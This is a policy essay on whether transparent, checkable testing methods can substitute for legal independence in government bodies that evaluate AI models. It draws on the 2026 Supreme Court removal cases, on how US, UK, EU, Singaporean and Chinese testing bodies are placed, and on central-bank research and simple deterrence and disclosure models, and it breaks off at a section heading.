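# Can verifiable competence replace regulatory independence in AI oversight?

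## What regulatory independence is for, and which AI oversight bodies lack it

Governments now test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, before or after release, for abilities that could harm the public, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The testers report their findings to ministers, the companies and sometimes the public. Most testers work in or close to a ministry. Legislatures have often set up independent regulators for other technical judgements, such as those on nuclear plants, dangerous consumer goods or interest rates. The government cannot dismiss these regulators' leaders just because it dislikes their conclusions.

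The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) left less room for independent regulators in the United States. Congress may no longer shield the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal by the president. One alternative is to leave the body that tests AI systems under political control but have it work openly enough, using methods others can repeat, for outsiders to catch a false or slanted result. How far this can replace independence depends on what purposes independence served.

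### Independence, from whom, and competence

A public body is politically independent when it is protected from direction, dismissal or budget pressure by the government of the day. American lawyers use a narrower test. The law firm Paul, Weiss calls an agency "independent" if the president can remove its principal officers only for cause, which usually means for how they did the job and not for their policies. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) lists more sources of independence: rules on appointment and removal, staggered terms so that no single president can replace everyone, funding from outside the yearly budget, and a professional culture that supports people who resist political pressure. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has all of these. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and it funds itself with interest on government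 securities it owns.

Formal independence is what the law grants a body, and actual independence is how freely the body acts in practice. The two often differ. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, pointed out that presidents had plenty of influence over the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) even while its commissioners had legal protection. The president names the chair, and the White House budget office can put pressure on an agency through its funding. The commission's priorities shifted from one administration to the next. A body with no legal protection can also work undisturbed for years because custom or lack of interest keeps ministers from interfering.

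Rebecca Slaughter, the dismissed FTC commissioner in *Trump v. Slaughter*, said that independence lets boards decide "on the merits, about the facts", in an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the companion case about the Federal Reserve, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that if any misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would know it, and the knowledge would weigh on every statement and vote. The threat of removal can therefore influence decisions without anyone carrying it out, giving an order or writing a memo, so an investigator might later find no evidence of it.

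The second purpose of independence is to make a regulator's findings credible. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1790 that even the suspicion of political manipulation would harm a national bank under public direction. Roberts drew on this argument to explain why it matters that the Federal Reserve appears independent as well as being so. Similarly, a foreign government or a hospital has less reason to trust a clean result from an AI tester if a minister can sack the tester's director, even when the testing was honest.

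The case against independence is serious. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that officials whom the president cannot remove answer to nobody whom the voters can remove, and that making an agency independent of the president tends to increase the influence of Congress more than that of experts. This argument is strong when a decision trades one public good against another, but much weaker when the question is whether a model can write a working cyberattack, because the answer is a fact that an election does not change.

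Independence from industry is separate from independence from government. It means that the firms being tested do not influence the tester through pay, access terms or pressure. A private laboratory that lives on contracts from AI companies may lack this independence even if it owes nothing to any minister. A ministry's own team may also lack it, because even without company money it may need the companies' goodwill to see their models. Caputo wrote mainly about this problem as it arises inside the companies. At OpenAI in 2024, the chief executive appointed the safety group that judged the company's own models, and Caputo proposed giving such groups protection from removal and a fund of their own. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, calls for safety evaluation that is insulated from industry partnerships. The British parliament's Science,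 Innovation and Technology Committee raised a related worry about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken what the committee called a lobbying role with the AI company Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research.

Competence is separate from independence. A commissioner with a protected term may know little about the subject, and an official whom the minister can dismiss at will may be an excellent malware analyst. But skill alone cannot replace independence, because skilled people under pressure can distort their findings skilfully. The possible replacement is verifiable competence, meaning technical work whose quality outsiders can check without trusting the body that did it.

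### Six acts of oversight

Examining an AI model involves at least six distinct acts, and pressure can affect each one. Deciding where independence matters therefore requires considering these acts separately instead of treating oversight as a single activity.

Suppose a technology minister has persuaded a company to build a data centre in a town that badly needs the jobs. The company plans to announce the data centre the same week it launches a new model. The ministry's testing institute has a month to examine the model before the launch. The minister wants the launch to go ahead and sincerely believes the danger is exaggerated.

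1. Choosing what to test. The minister's office suggests that the institute concentrate on cyberattacks, where everyone expects a reassuring result, and leave biology for the next quarter.
2. Getting access. The testers want a month with the model and a version without its safety filters. The company offers one week with the finished product. The institute could hold out, but the minister has already told the company that a week will do.
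3. Running the test. Halfway through, the ministry moves the institute's two best engineers to another project. The remaining staff give the model ten tries at each task where they had planned a hundred, and they drop the software tools that would have helped it most.
4. Reading the result. The model completes three of twenty attack tasks. A first draft calls this a substantial risk. The director, whose contract comes up for renewal in spring, changes "substantial" to "limited". The numbers stay as they were.
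5. Publishing the result. The report goes to the minister's office for a check of the facts and comes back after the launch, or it never comes back.
6. Acting on it. The institute's staff still recommend a delay. The minister thanks them and lets the launch proceed.

This takes little lying, and nobody in the story falsifies a number. At the first and fifth acts, the pressure works through selective reporting, which means choosing which tests to run or publish so that true results give a false picture. At the third, it reduces the tester's effort, and a tester who tries less hard finds less. Somebody writes down a doubtful judgement only at the fourth, and a reader with the raw numbers could at least dispute it.

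The company could apply pressure at most of the same points, and it has the most influence over the second act because it owns the model. The sixth act, deciding whether to accept a known risk for the sake of jobs, is a political choice, and one can reasonably argue that an elected minister should make it and answer for it. That argument does not apply to the first five acts, which determine what the minister and the voters know when the choice comes.

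### What the Supreme Court decided

The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress created it in 1914 and gave it five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of the three faults and told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

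Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a unanimous Supreme Court decision from 1935. President Franklin Roosevelt had also fired an FTC commissioner without giving a lawful cause, and the justices upheld the commissioner's protection against such a firing. They reasoned that the agency's work was partly like a court's and partly like a legislature's, and therefore not part of the executive power that the Constitution gives the president.

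On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution vests the executive power in one president, who can be responsible for subordinates only if free to dismiss them. In his view the FTC plainly exercises that power, because it makes rules with the force of law, judges cases and orders firms to comply, and sues for penalties that have run into billions of dollars. The same reasoning holds that any agency carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties is exercising the president's power.

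The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections against removal. In her dissent, Sotomayor names several, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters. Those protections are now on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The justices also left open whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint, and the decision may affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants. Any effect on civil servants could matter more to AI testing than what happens to the commissioners, because civil servants do most of the work in the first five acts.

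The Court ruled separately on the Federal Reserve the same day. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. Cook sued, and the justices voted five to four to let her stay in office while the case continues, because the president had given her neither proper notice nor a chance to respond. They also held that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional because the Federal Reserve follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept free of presidential control. The law firm DLA Piper's note *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) stresses that this is an interim ruling and that the president may try again to remove her with a proper procedure. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension"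 between the two decisions.

Congress can probably no longer create an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. A body that could compel a company to hand over its model, fine it or block a release would be carrying out a mandate against private parties, so the president could remove its head at will. The Federal Reserve's exception offers little help. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that judges may look for precedents from the founding era when they consider other exceptions, and AI testing has no obvious precedent from that period.

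Roberts distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress, and wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. An AI tester that reported to Congress, relied on access companies gave voluntarily and could not order anything might therefore keep a head protected from removal. No court has ruled on such an arrangement for AI. The tester would choose and run tests, interpret the results and publish them, while the power to compel access or action would stay with the president.

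Congress also keeps its power over agency procedure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for agencies. A law requiring a testing body to publish its methods would resemble those rules more than a limit on firing officials, although a president might well contest it.

### Where the AI testing bodies sit

The main American tester of AI models had no such protection for *Slaughter* to remove. It is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, which is part of the Commerce Department. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence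 (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also lists a duty that is awkward for a safety tester, which is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The centre's director answers to the head of NIST, the commerce secretary and ultimately the president, and officials in this chain used their power freely in 2026. In April the commerce department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) described Burns as ousted after four days and reported a widespread belief that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was the reason. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder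 account, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the joining formalities. The difference hardly matters for independence, because on either account the department reversed its choice within days and did not have to show cause.

The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the Commerce Department said NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would continue to oversee the centre. Control then moved closer to the president. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, and the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House. In November two former officials said the centre's staff had been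 asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried their account, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people welcomed the new arrangement because closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and money. They may be right, but the arrangement still leaves the centre open to all three kinds of pressure in the definition of political independence: direction, dismissal and budget.

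The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has been more stable but is no more legally independent of ministers. When it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), it described itself as a research organisation "in the heart of the UK government". In July 2026 a new prime minister broke up DSIT as part of a wider reorganisation, set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that AI policy and "engagement with" the institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that the institute itself moved there too.

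In August Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on AI, became director of the AI Security Institute, which he had helped to set up (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). DSIT's job advertisement offered a Civil Service pension, which suggests an ordinary civil service post. That would give the director some security as an employee, because by convention officials, not ministers, manage the civil service. It would not protect the institute, as the summer's reorganisation showed. The government has promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*. A statute could set a fixed term and grounds for dismissal, but it could also leave both to ministers.

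British governments have never claimed that the institute is a regulator. In April the minister Kanishka Narayan told parliament that its role is to build evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, says the institute should sit inside government because tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. This is the best argument against moving such a body further from government, and it applies in the United States as much as in Britain. But keeping the institute inside government also makes it harder to hold accountable to anyone except ministers. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the chair of a House of Commons committee, complained to de Zoete in September that the committee's July request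 for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

The European Union's AI Office has far more legal power and an unusual kind of independence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it in 2024 inside its own department for digital policy. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine the companies, and the AI Office does this work for it. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a French or German minister has no formal means of directing the office, but the commissioners do. The Commission also appoints the office's head, who is one of its own officials, and can reassign them. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce the rest of it to act independently and impartially, but the AI Office, its most powerful tester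 of models, is part of a political executive.

In 2024 Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. Its head therefore works at a university rather than in a ministry, although the state funds the centre and the university is public. This arrangement gives the head some distance from ministers in daily work but no legal protection from them.

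China has no single counterpart. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in exchanges with foreign institutes, is a network of universities, laboratories and state bodies. One of its members, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to the industry ministry. A separate agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has the power to keep products off the market and since 2023 has required security assessments of many public chatbots and similar services. It is under political control by design and answers to the leadership of the Communist Party.

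On the public record, none of the five bodies has a head protected the way FTC commissioners were until June 2026. The bodies differ more in power. The European and Chinese ones can compel companies to act, while the American and British ones depend on what companies will agree to at the second act.

### A question that evidence can answer

If AI testers are going to remain under political control, it is more useful to ask for which of the six acts outside checking can replace independence than to ask whether competence can replace it in general.

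Checking replaces independence for a given act if an outsider with no reason to trust the tester could tell that a minister had distorted the act, and could tell early and publicly enough that the minister would expect exposure. Both conditions are necessary. Independence removes the minister's threat against the tester in advance, while checking only makes that threat riskier to use. A check that arrives two years after the launch, or that only the ministry's own auditors can perform, therefore deters very little.

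An outsider needs different things to check each act. Checking the choice of tests takes the list that the institute drew up before it saw any results, and enough knowledge of the field to notice that biology is missing. Checking access takes a record of which version of the model the company supplied and for how long. A suspicious reader can rerun a test with the same materials and model, and can dispute the interpretation of the result if the raw scores are public. Publication is harder to check, because a reader cannot tell that a report is missing if nobody has disclosed that it exists. At the sixth act, the outsider can see that a minister ignored a warning if the warning became public, but can do no more about it than any other voter.

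Evidence can count for or against the idea at each of these points separately. If officials whom a minister could have dismissed kept publishing correct but unwelcome results for decades, that would suggest that something other than legal protection was shielding them from pressure, and it would be worth knowing whether it was open methods. If a body with open methods slanted its findings and outsiders took years to notice, it would matter a great deal at which of these points the body introduced the slant.

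## Theory and cross-country statistics: when a promise anyone can check replaces an independent agency

Economists have studied central banks more closely than any other kind of independent agency. Some have asked whether a government could do without central bank independence if it made a promise simple enough for anyone to check. Their theories and statistics are the closest thing to a direct test of whether checking can replace independence, although the promise concerns inflation.

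### Why a government gains by breaking its word

Suppose a government promises that prices will not rise next year, and workers and employers believe it and sign wage contracts. The government can then let the money supply grow faster than the promise allows. Prices rise while wages stay fixed, so labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. Unemployment falls, perhaps just before an election. But workers understand this, so next time they ask for higher wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Policymakers have an incentive to promise low inflation and then break the promise, a problem that Bernhard, Broz and Clark (2002) call time-inconsistency in *The Political Economy of Monetary Institutions*.

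A simple version of a model that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983 puts numbers on it. Let π be actual inflation and e the inflation people expected, both in per cent. The government gains 4 units for every point of surprise inflation and loses half the square of inflation itself:

payoff = 4(π − e) − π²/2

The government does best by choosing 4 per cent inflation whatever people expect, because at that level the gain from one more point of inflation equals the extra harm. If people expect zero, the government's payoff is 0 if it delivers zero and 16 − 8 = 8 if it delivers 4, so it has a reason to cheat. People who see this expect 4 per cent, and the payoff falls to −8. Keeping inflation at zero when everyone expects 4 would be worse, at −16, because firms would be paying wages they could not afford. The government could have had 0 instead of −8 if people had been able to believe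 a promise of zero inflation.

The usual answer was to delegate monetary policy, as Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985, to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. In the example, a banker who valued each percentage point of surprise inflation at 1 instead of 4 would choose inflation of 1 per cent, people would expect 1 per cent, and the government's payoff would be −0.5. Delegation works only if the government does not interfere with the banker, so economists came to recommend legal independence.

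A minister in charge of AI testing is similarly tempted to promise honest publication before any results exist, and then to soften a bad result when it arrives. Anyone who foresees this will trust every good result less, including the honest ones.

### A promise that everyone can watch

In *Political System Transparency and Monetary Commitment Regimes*, Broz (2002) questioned whether delegation solves the problem. The economist Bennett McCallum had objected that delegation "merely relocates" it, because a government that might break its promise about inflation might also break its promise to leave the central bank alone. Broz answered that a promise restrains a government only if breaking it has consequences, and a breach must be noticed before anyone can punish it. The restraint therefore depends on how easily the public can detect and punish a broken promise.

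The alternative to central bank independence was the fixed exchange rate, or peg. The government promises to exchange its currency for another, such as the dollar, at a set rate. If it then prints too much money, domestic prices rise and the currency becomes overvalued, so the central bank has to spend its foreign reserves to hold the rate. Speculators see the reserves shrinking and rush to sell the currency before they run out, and the peg collapses publicly. Broz cites Richard Cooper's finding that a devaluation roughly doubled the chance that a government would fall. Finance ministers who presided over a devaluation were more than twice as likely as others to lose their jobs within a year.

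A breach of central bank independence is much harder to see. A minister can pressure the bank informally, and a threat to change its law may be enough. If money growth then picks up, the government can blame an unexpected shift in the demand for money, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise, because money affects prices only after a long and uncertain delay. Even specialists find it hard to measure how freely a central bank acts, so most score its statute instead.

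Something else must then make the independence believable, and Broz proposed open politics. Banks, pensioners and holders of government bonds lose money to inflation, so they have reason to watch how ministers treat the central bank. Opposition politicians gain by exposing interference, and a free press can report it. Broz mentions President Richard Nixon's "dirty tricks" against Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, which backfired and embarrassed the administration. In an autocracy, few people can watch for interference or expose it. An autocrat who sincerely wants low inflation therefore gains little from a law declaring the central bank independent, and should choose a peg, because people can see whether a peg holds even when they cannot watch the government.

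A country that fixes its exchange rate cannot use monetary policy in a recession, and output varies more in countries with pegs. Independent central bankers can respond to events. Broz therefore expected governments to choose central bank independence where open politics made it credible, and to accept a peg where no other promise would be believed.

For a tester of AI models, the equivalent of a peg would be a promise to run a published list of tests on every major model and release all the scores on a fixed date. Anyone could check whether the tester had kept the promise. But it would be rigid, because a list written in January may omit a danger that appears in June, and a tester allowed to depart from the list to cover that danger could also depart from it for bad reasons.

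### Broz's two tests

Broz first tested whether closed political systems choose pegs more often. The data covered up to 152 countries from 1973 to 1995, but gaps reduced the main sample to 109 countries and about 2,300 yearly observations. Broz sorted exchange-rate arrangements into four classes, from freely floating to fixed, and measured political openness on a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). The analysis controlled for each country's arrangement in the previous year, wealth, size, trade, financial openness and reserves. It also controlled for the worldwide decline in pegging, from 87 per cent of countries in 1973 to 36 per cent in 1995.

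With all of this taken into account, the estimated probability of a peg was about 58 per cent for a fully autocratic country and about 44 per cent for a fully democratic one. The 95 per cent margins of error did not quite overlap, so the difference is statistically significant, but it is not large, and many democracies pegged too.

The other test bears more directly on whether independence works without outside scrutiny. Broz compared average inflation in 69 countries between 1973 and 1989 with an index of legal central bank independence built from 16 features of each bank's statute. Legal independence on its own had no significant relation to inflation. When Broz let the effect vary with political openness, it appeared only in countries that scored above eight out of ten on the democracy scale. Replacing the democracy scale with an index of civil liberties gave a similar and somewhat stronger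 result.

Among countries with weak civil liberties, those with more legally independent central banks had higher inflation. Broz called this a puzzle and suggested that the least credible governments might try hardest to declare their central banks independent. The estimates for these countries are too uncertain to conclude that legal independence does harm there, and it is safer to say that people could learn little from it.

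Pegs were associated with lower inflation, and Broz concluded that they work whatever the political system. The regressions offer limited evidence for that conclusion because they estimate a single average effect for pegs across all countries and do not test whether it differs between politically open and closed ones. The finding about independence also weakens when Broz adds every control. It is then not significant at the 5 per cent level on the democracy measure, though it still is on the civil liberties measure. Broz described the support for this part of the argument as modest.

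### Scrutiny or the power to block

Keefer and Stasavage (2002), in *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments*, proposed a different reason why politics matters. They argued that central bank independence works where a country has several veto players, meaning parties or institutions that must all agree before the law can change. A government that needs a coalition partner's consent to overrule the central bank cannot easily do so, whether or not anyone is watching. Their tests supported this, and also found that pegs reduced inflation more where the public could not easily tell bad policy from bad luck, while independence was no more effective there.

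If Broz is right, journalists, rival politicians and outside experts can protect an AI tester simply by being able to see what happens to it. Keefer and Stasavage's view implies that somebody must also hold the formal power to stop the government. An American president who can dismiss an agency head without anyone's consent faces no veto player in doing so, however many people are watching. Broz did add a count of veto players to the inflation analysis. Its estimated effect was in the direction Keefer and Stasavage predicted but narrowly missed statistical significance, while the estimate for political openness hardly changed. With fewer than 70 countries, and with openness and veto players tending to occur together, the data cannot settle which of the two is responsible.

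Later studies have more data. Bodea and Hicks (2014), in *Price Stability and Central Bank Independence*, described the earlier evidence as mixed and re-examined it for 78 countries from 1973 to 2008. They separated two ways in which independence could lower inflation: the bank may print less money, or the public may come to believe that it will. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025) studied reforms to central bank laws in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. Reforms that increased independence improved both monetary discipline and credibility, most of all in democracies. This agrees with Broz on the main point and covers more than twice as many countries.

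According to the abstract of the longer working paper, Romelli (2025), independence had its strongest effect in countries with flexible exchange rates and in countries without a declared monetary policy strategy. This fits Broz's idea of substitution, because independence mattered most where the government had made no other promise that people could check. The paper also found that large reforms took ten years to achieve their full effect on discipline, and that reforms did more in countries that had not reversed earlier ones. A government cannot quickly gain trust by passing a new statute, and presumably not by adopting a new publication policy either.

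Outside central banking, Jordana and Rosas (2014) similarly concluded from the record of banking regulators in 81 countries that the benefits of independence depended largely on the political context (*Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making*).

### Openness inside the agency

A peg replaces the agency's judgement altogether. AI testing will always need some judgement, so it also matters whether an agency can keep its discretion and still earn trust by being open about how it decides.

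In *Central Bank Independence, Accountability and Transparency*, Hughes Hallett and Libich argued on theoretical grounds that an explicit, public inflation target can replace a central bank's freedom to choose its own goal. In their model, either arrangement lowers inflation and builds credibility. They judged the target better for society because it is easier to monitor. They also warned that independent central bankers may resist a target if they find public scrutiny intrusive. They therefore recommended the order that Britain followed, in which the government sets the target first and then lets the Bank of England decide how to meet it. Their argument concerns the choice of goals and does not justify letting ministers interfere with the bank's methods, which the British model protects.

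In *Central Bank Transparency*, Dincer and Eichengreen (2009) scored the openness of 100 central banks from 1998 to 2006 on 15 items, such as whether the bank published its forecasts, minutes and votes. The average score rose from 3.4 to 5.4, and no bank became less open. Inflation varied less in countries with more open central banks, but shocks to inflation did not fade any faster. In 2008, Christopher Crowe and Ellen Meade built a very similar index for 37 countries to compare transparency with independence.

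Dincer and Eichengreen also found that central banks were more open in democracies and in countries with strong, stable institutions. This complicates the hope that openness can replace missing safeguards, because the countries that most needed a substitute were the least likely to adopt it. Openness also lasts only while officials keep publishing minutes and forecasts, whereas currency markets make a peg visible.

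Dincer and Eichengreen's evidence on the effects of central banks' openness also has a problem. Stable inflation might make central banks more willing to be open, so they used political conditions to isolate the part of openness that inflation could not have caused. That method is sound only if politics affects the variability of inflation through central banks' openness alone. Broz's results suggest it does not, because political openness in those data also changed how well legal independence worked.

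Openness can even expose an agency to pressure. Dincer and Eichengreen report that the European Central Bank then refused to publish its board's minutes and votes because members would face pressure from their own countries. An AI tester's staff could face similar pressure if they signed their individual judgements. Publishing raw scores and methods lets outsiders check the work without showing a minister which employee argued for harsher wording.

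The most relevant study of ordinary regulators is less encouraging about reporting duties. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (Koop and Hanretty, 2016) covers competition authorities, which police cartels and mergers, in 30 rich countries between 2005 and 2014. Koop and Hanretty scored each authority's statute on 18 items of independence, such as terms of office and grounds for dismissal, and 11 items of accountability, such as duties to send budgets, plans and annual reports to government or parliament. They compared these scores with star ratings from the *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication that surveys lawyers and economists who deal with the authorities.

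An otherwise average authority had a 20 per cent chance of earning four stars or more. Moving it into the top fifth for legal independence raised the chance to just over 40 per cent, a bigger improvement than adding 100 staff. Moving it into the top fifth for accountability lowered the chance to 11.6 per cent, though this effect was not significant in every version of the analysis. The analysis also did not confirm that accountability makes independence work better.

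This counts against the idea that paperwork can replace protection from dismissal. It is weaker evidence about verifiable competence, because an annual report to a minister does not let an outsider redo the work. Koop and Hanretty suggested that routine reporting may add red tape, or may let politics in indirectly when officials anticipate what politicians want to read. They did not measure whether an authority published enough of its data and economic analysis for a rival economist to repeat the analysis.

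The effect of independence also calls for some caution. Authorities earn higher ratings for pursuing politically sensitive cases, including government-sponsored distortions of competition, so a high rating partly reflects independent behaviour as well as skill. Koop and Hanretty excluded authorities inside ministries, such as the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division. They compared more independent agencies with less independent ones, and most AI testers resemble the authorities left out.

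Individual authorities also differed widely from the average. The US Federal Trade Commission, whose protection the Supreme Court removed in 2026, scored high on legal independence and earned five stars. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also earned five stars, despite having one of the lower independence scores in the sample. Mexico's authority had the highest independence score after its 2013 reform but earned three stars. Something other than the statute kept the German office's reputation high, but a cross-country regression cannot identify it.

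### What comparisons between countries cannot show

The main difficulty with all these studies is that governments choose their institutions. A country whose citizens hate inflation may both protect its central bank and keep inflation low, even if the protection has no effect. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial sector causes both. Broz controlled for the size of the financial sector and the results held, but size is only a rough measure of how hard bankers lobby. Comparing the same country before and after a change in the law would be better. For a long time researchers could seldom do this, because fewer than half the 72 countries in the standard data changed their central bank's legal independence between 1950 and 1989. Newer work by Jung and colleagues does use reforms, but governments also choose when to reform, and may do so when they have already decided to lower inflation.

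The statistics also rely on legal independence, which can differ from actual independence. Bernhard and colleagues note that in the 1990s the central bank of Kyrgyzstan scored higher on legal independence than the Federal Reserve. Researchers have tried to measure actual independence by how often governments replace the governor, but an obedient governor may stay in office for decades. Declared pegs can also mislead, because many governments that claim a fixed exchange rate adjust it often. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* argues that the statistical case for independence is flawed, partly because the studies overlook independence in practice.

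Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, describe a long causal chain in which legal independence has to produce actual independence, which has to change decisions, which have to change outcomes. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, conclude that legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

The public can observe inflation more easily than AI danger, and this difference matters more than any of these statistical problems. Everyone who buys food eventually learns whether the government kept prices stable. Even a government that falsifies the official index, as Argentina's did for years, cannot stop people from noticing what they pay. But a false claim that a model cannot help build a weapon may go uncontradicted for years. The central bank studies therefore support the conditional claim that easily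 checked promises have replaced independence to some extent where outsiders could observe a breach without the government's help and punish the government for it.

AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* applies the idea to American policy, arguing that rules nobody can change for a fixed period can partly replace commissioners' protection from removal. It recommends that Congress write specific mandates, limit rule changes, require consistent analytical standards and strengthen disclosure. Whether such measures would keep an AI tester truthful depends on what happens after someone breaks them, which a simple calculation can help show.

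### Rechecks and penalties

Suppose a testing body can gain an amount g by slanting a report. An outsider rechecks the report with probability r. If the report is false, a recheck exposes it with probability d, and exposure costs the testing body a penalty F. A body that cares only about these gains and losses will report honestly when

r × d × F ≥ g

If the body gains 1 from a dishonest report, the penalty is 5 and a recheck has a 0.8 chance of detecting the dishonesty, then the expected penalty is 4r, where r is the share of reports that outsiders recheck. The body therefore stays honest if they recheck at least 25 per cent of its reports. Checking only a share helps because a full recheck can cost as much as the original test. Researchers have tried random rechecks, together with other changes, on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

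Catching lies doesn't deter them if nobody will impose the penalty. Suppose the only person with power over the testing body is the minister who wanted the slanted report. F is then zero, so the left side is zero even if outsiders recheck every report and catch every lie.

More often, a penalty is possible but not certain. If exposure leads to a penalty only one time in four, the expected penalty in the example falls to r × 0.8 × 0.25 × 5, or r. Outsiders would then have to recheck every report to keep the body honest, and if penalties were any rarer, no amount of rechecking would be enough. Broz's open politics matters here because an opposition party, a parliamentary committee or a newspaper makes it more likely that exposure will lead to a penalty. The penalty need not be a legal one. A testing institute is also penalized if it loses the trust of foreign governments and cannot recruit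 good scientists.

Political independence affects the other side of the inequality. If the minister can punish honesty, for example by declining to renew the director's contract, an honest director loses an amount m, and honesty requires r × d × F ≥ g + m. With the original numbers and m equal to 3, outsiders must recheck every report. If m is larger than 3, even that cannot keep the director honest. A protected term of office brings m close to zero, so a recheck rate of 25 per cent is enough again. But protection does not reduce g, because a director whom no minister can dismiss may still hope for a well-paid job at the company whose model is being tested.

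Outsiders who recheck only when they expect to find a lie will stop once the testing body becomes honest, and the body can then start lying again. Suppose a recheck costs an outside laboratory 0.2 and exposing a lie is worth 2 to it in reputation. If a recheck detects a lie with probability 0.8, rechecking is worthwhile only when at least 12.5 per cent of reports are false, since 0.125 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.2. Some lying will therefore persist. To get rid of it, someone has to pay for rechecks at a fixed rate, even when they find nothing for long periods.

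### When silence counts as evidence

People can recheck a report only if it is published, and a minister who dislikes a result may prefer to withhold it. Economists have a separate set of models for that case.

In separate papers published in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that withholding bad news can fail because people infer it from the silence. Suppose a testing body holds a safety score for a model, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely. It can publish or withhold the score but cannot forge it, and it wants the public to think the model is safe. If the public hears nothing, it might guess 50, so any body with a higher score would publish. The public would then realise that silence means a score below 50 and guess 25, so bodies with scores above 25 would publish too. This reasoning continues until only a body with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.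 The public can therefore treat silence as a score of 0, and no law is needed to compel publication.

This result depends on the public knowing that the score exists. Ronald Dye changed that assumption in 1985. In Dye's version the body may have no score at all, and it cannot prove that it has none. A body with a bad score can then hide among those that never ran the test. If p is the probability, in the public's eyes, that a score exists, the body hides every score below

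100 × s / (1 + s), where s = √(1 − p)

When p is 50 per cent, the body hides every score below about 41. When p is 90 per cent, it hides those below 24, and at 99 per cent, those below 9. As p approaches 100 per cent, the body hides almost no scores and the Grossman and Milgrom result returns. With p at 50 per cent, a member of the public who hears nothing should put the chance that the body is hiding a bad score at only 29 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify an accusation.

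Voluntary testing tends to keep p low, because if no report appears after a launch, outsiders may not know whether the tester found a danger, ran out of time or never received the model. A government could easily raise p by announcing which models its testers have received and when they will report. The announcement would reveal nothing sensitive about the results, but it would let journalists ask why a report is missing. A minister who wanted to be able to stay silent would have good reason to oppose such announcements.

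### One clean pass out of ten

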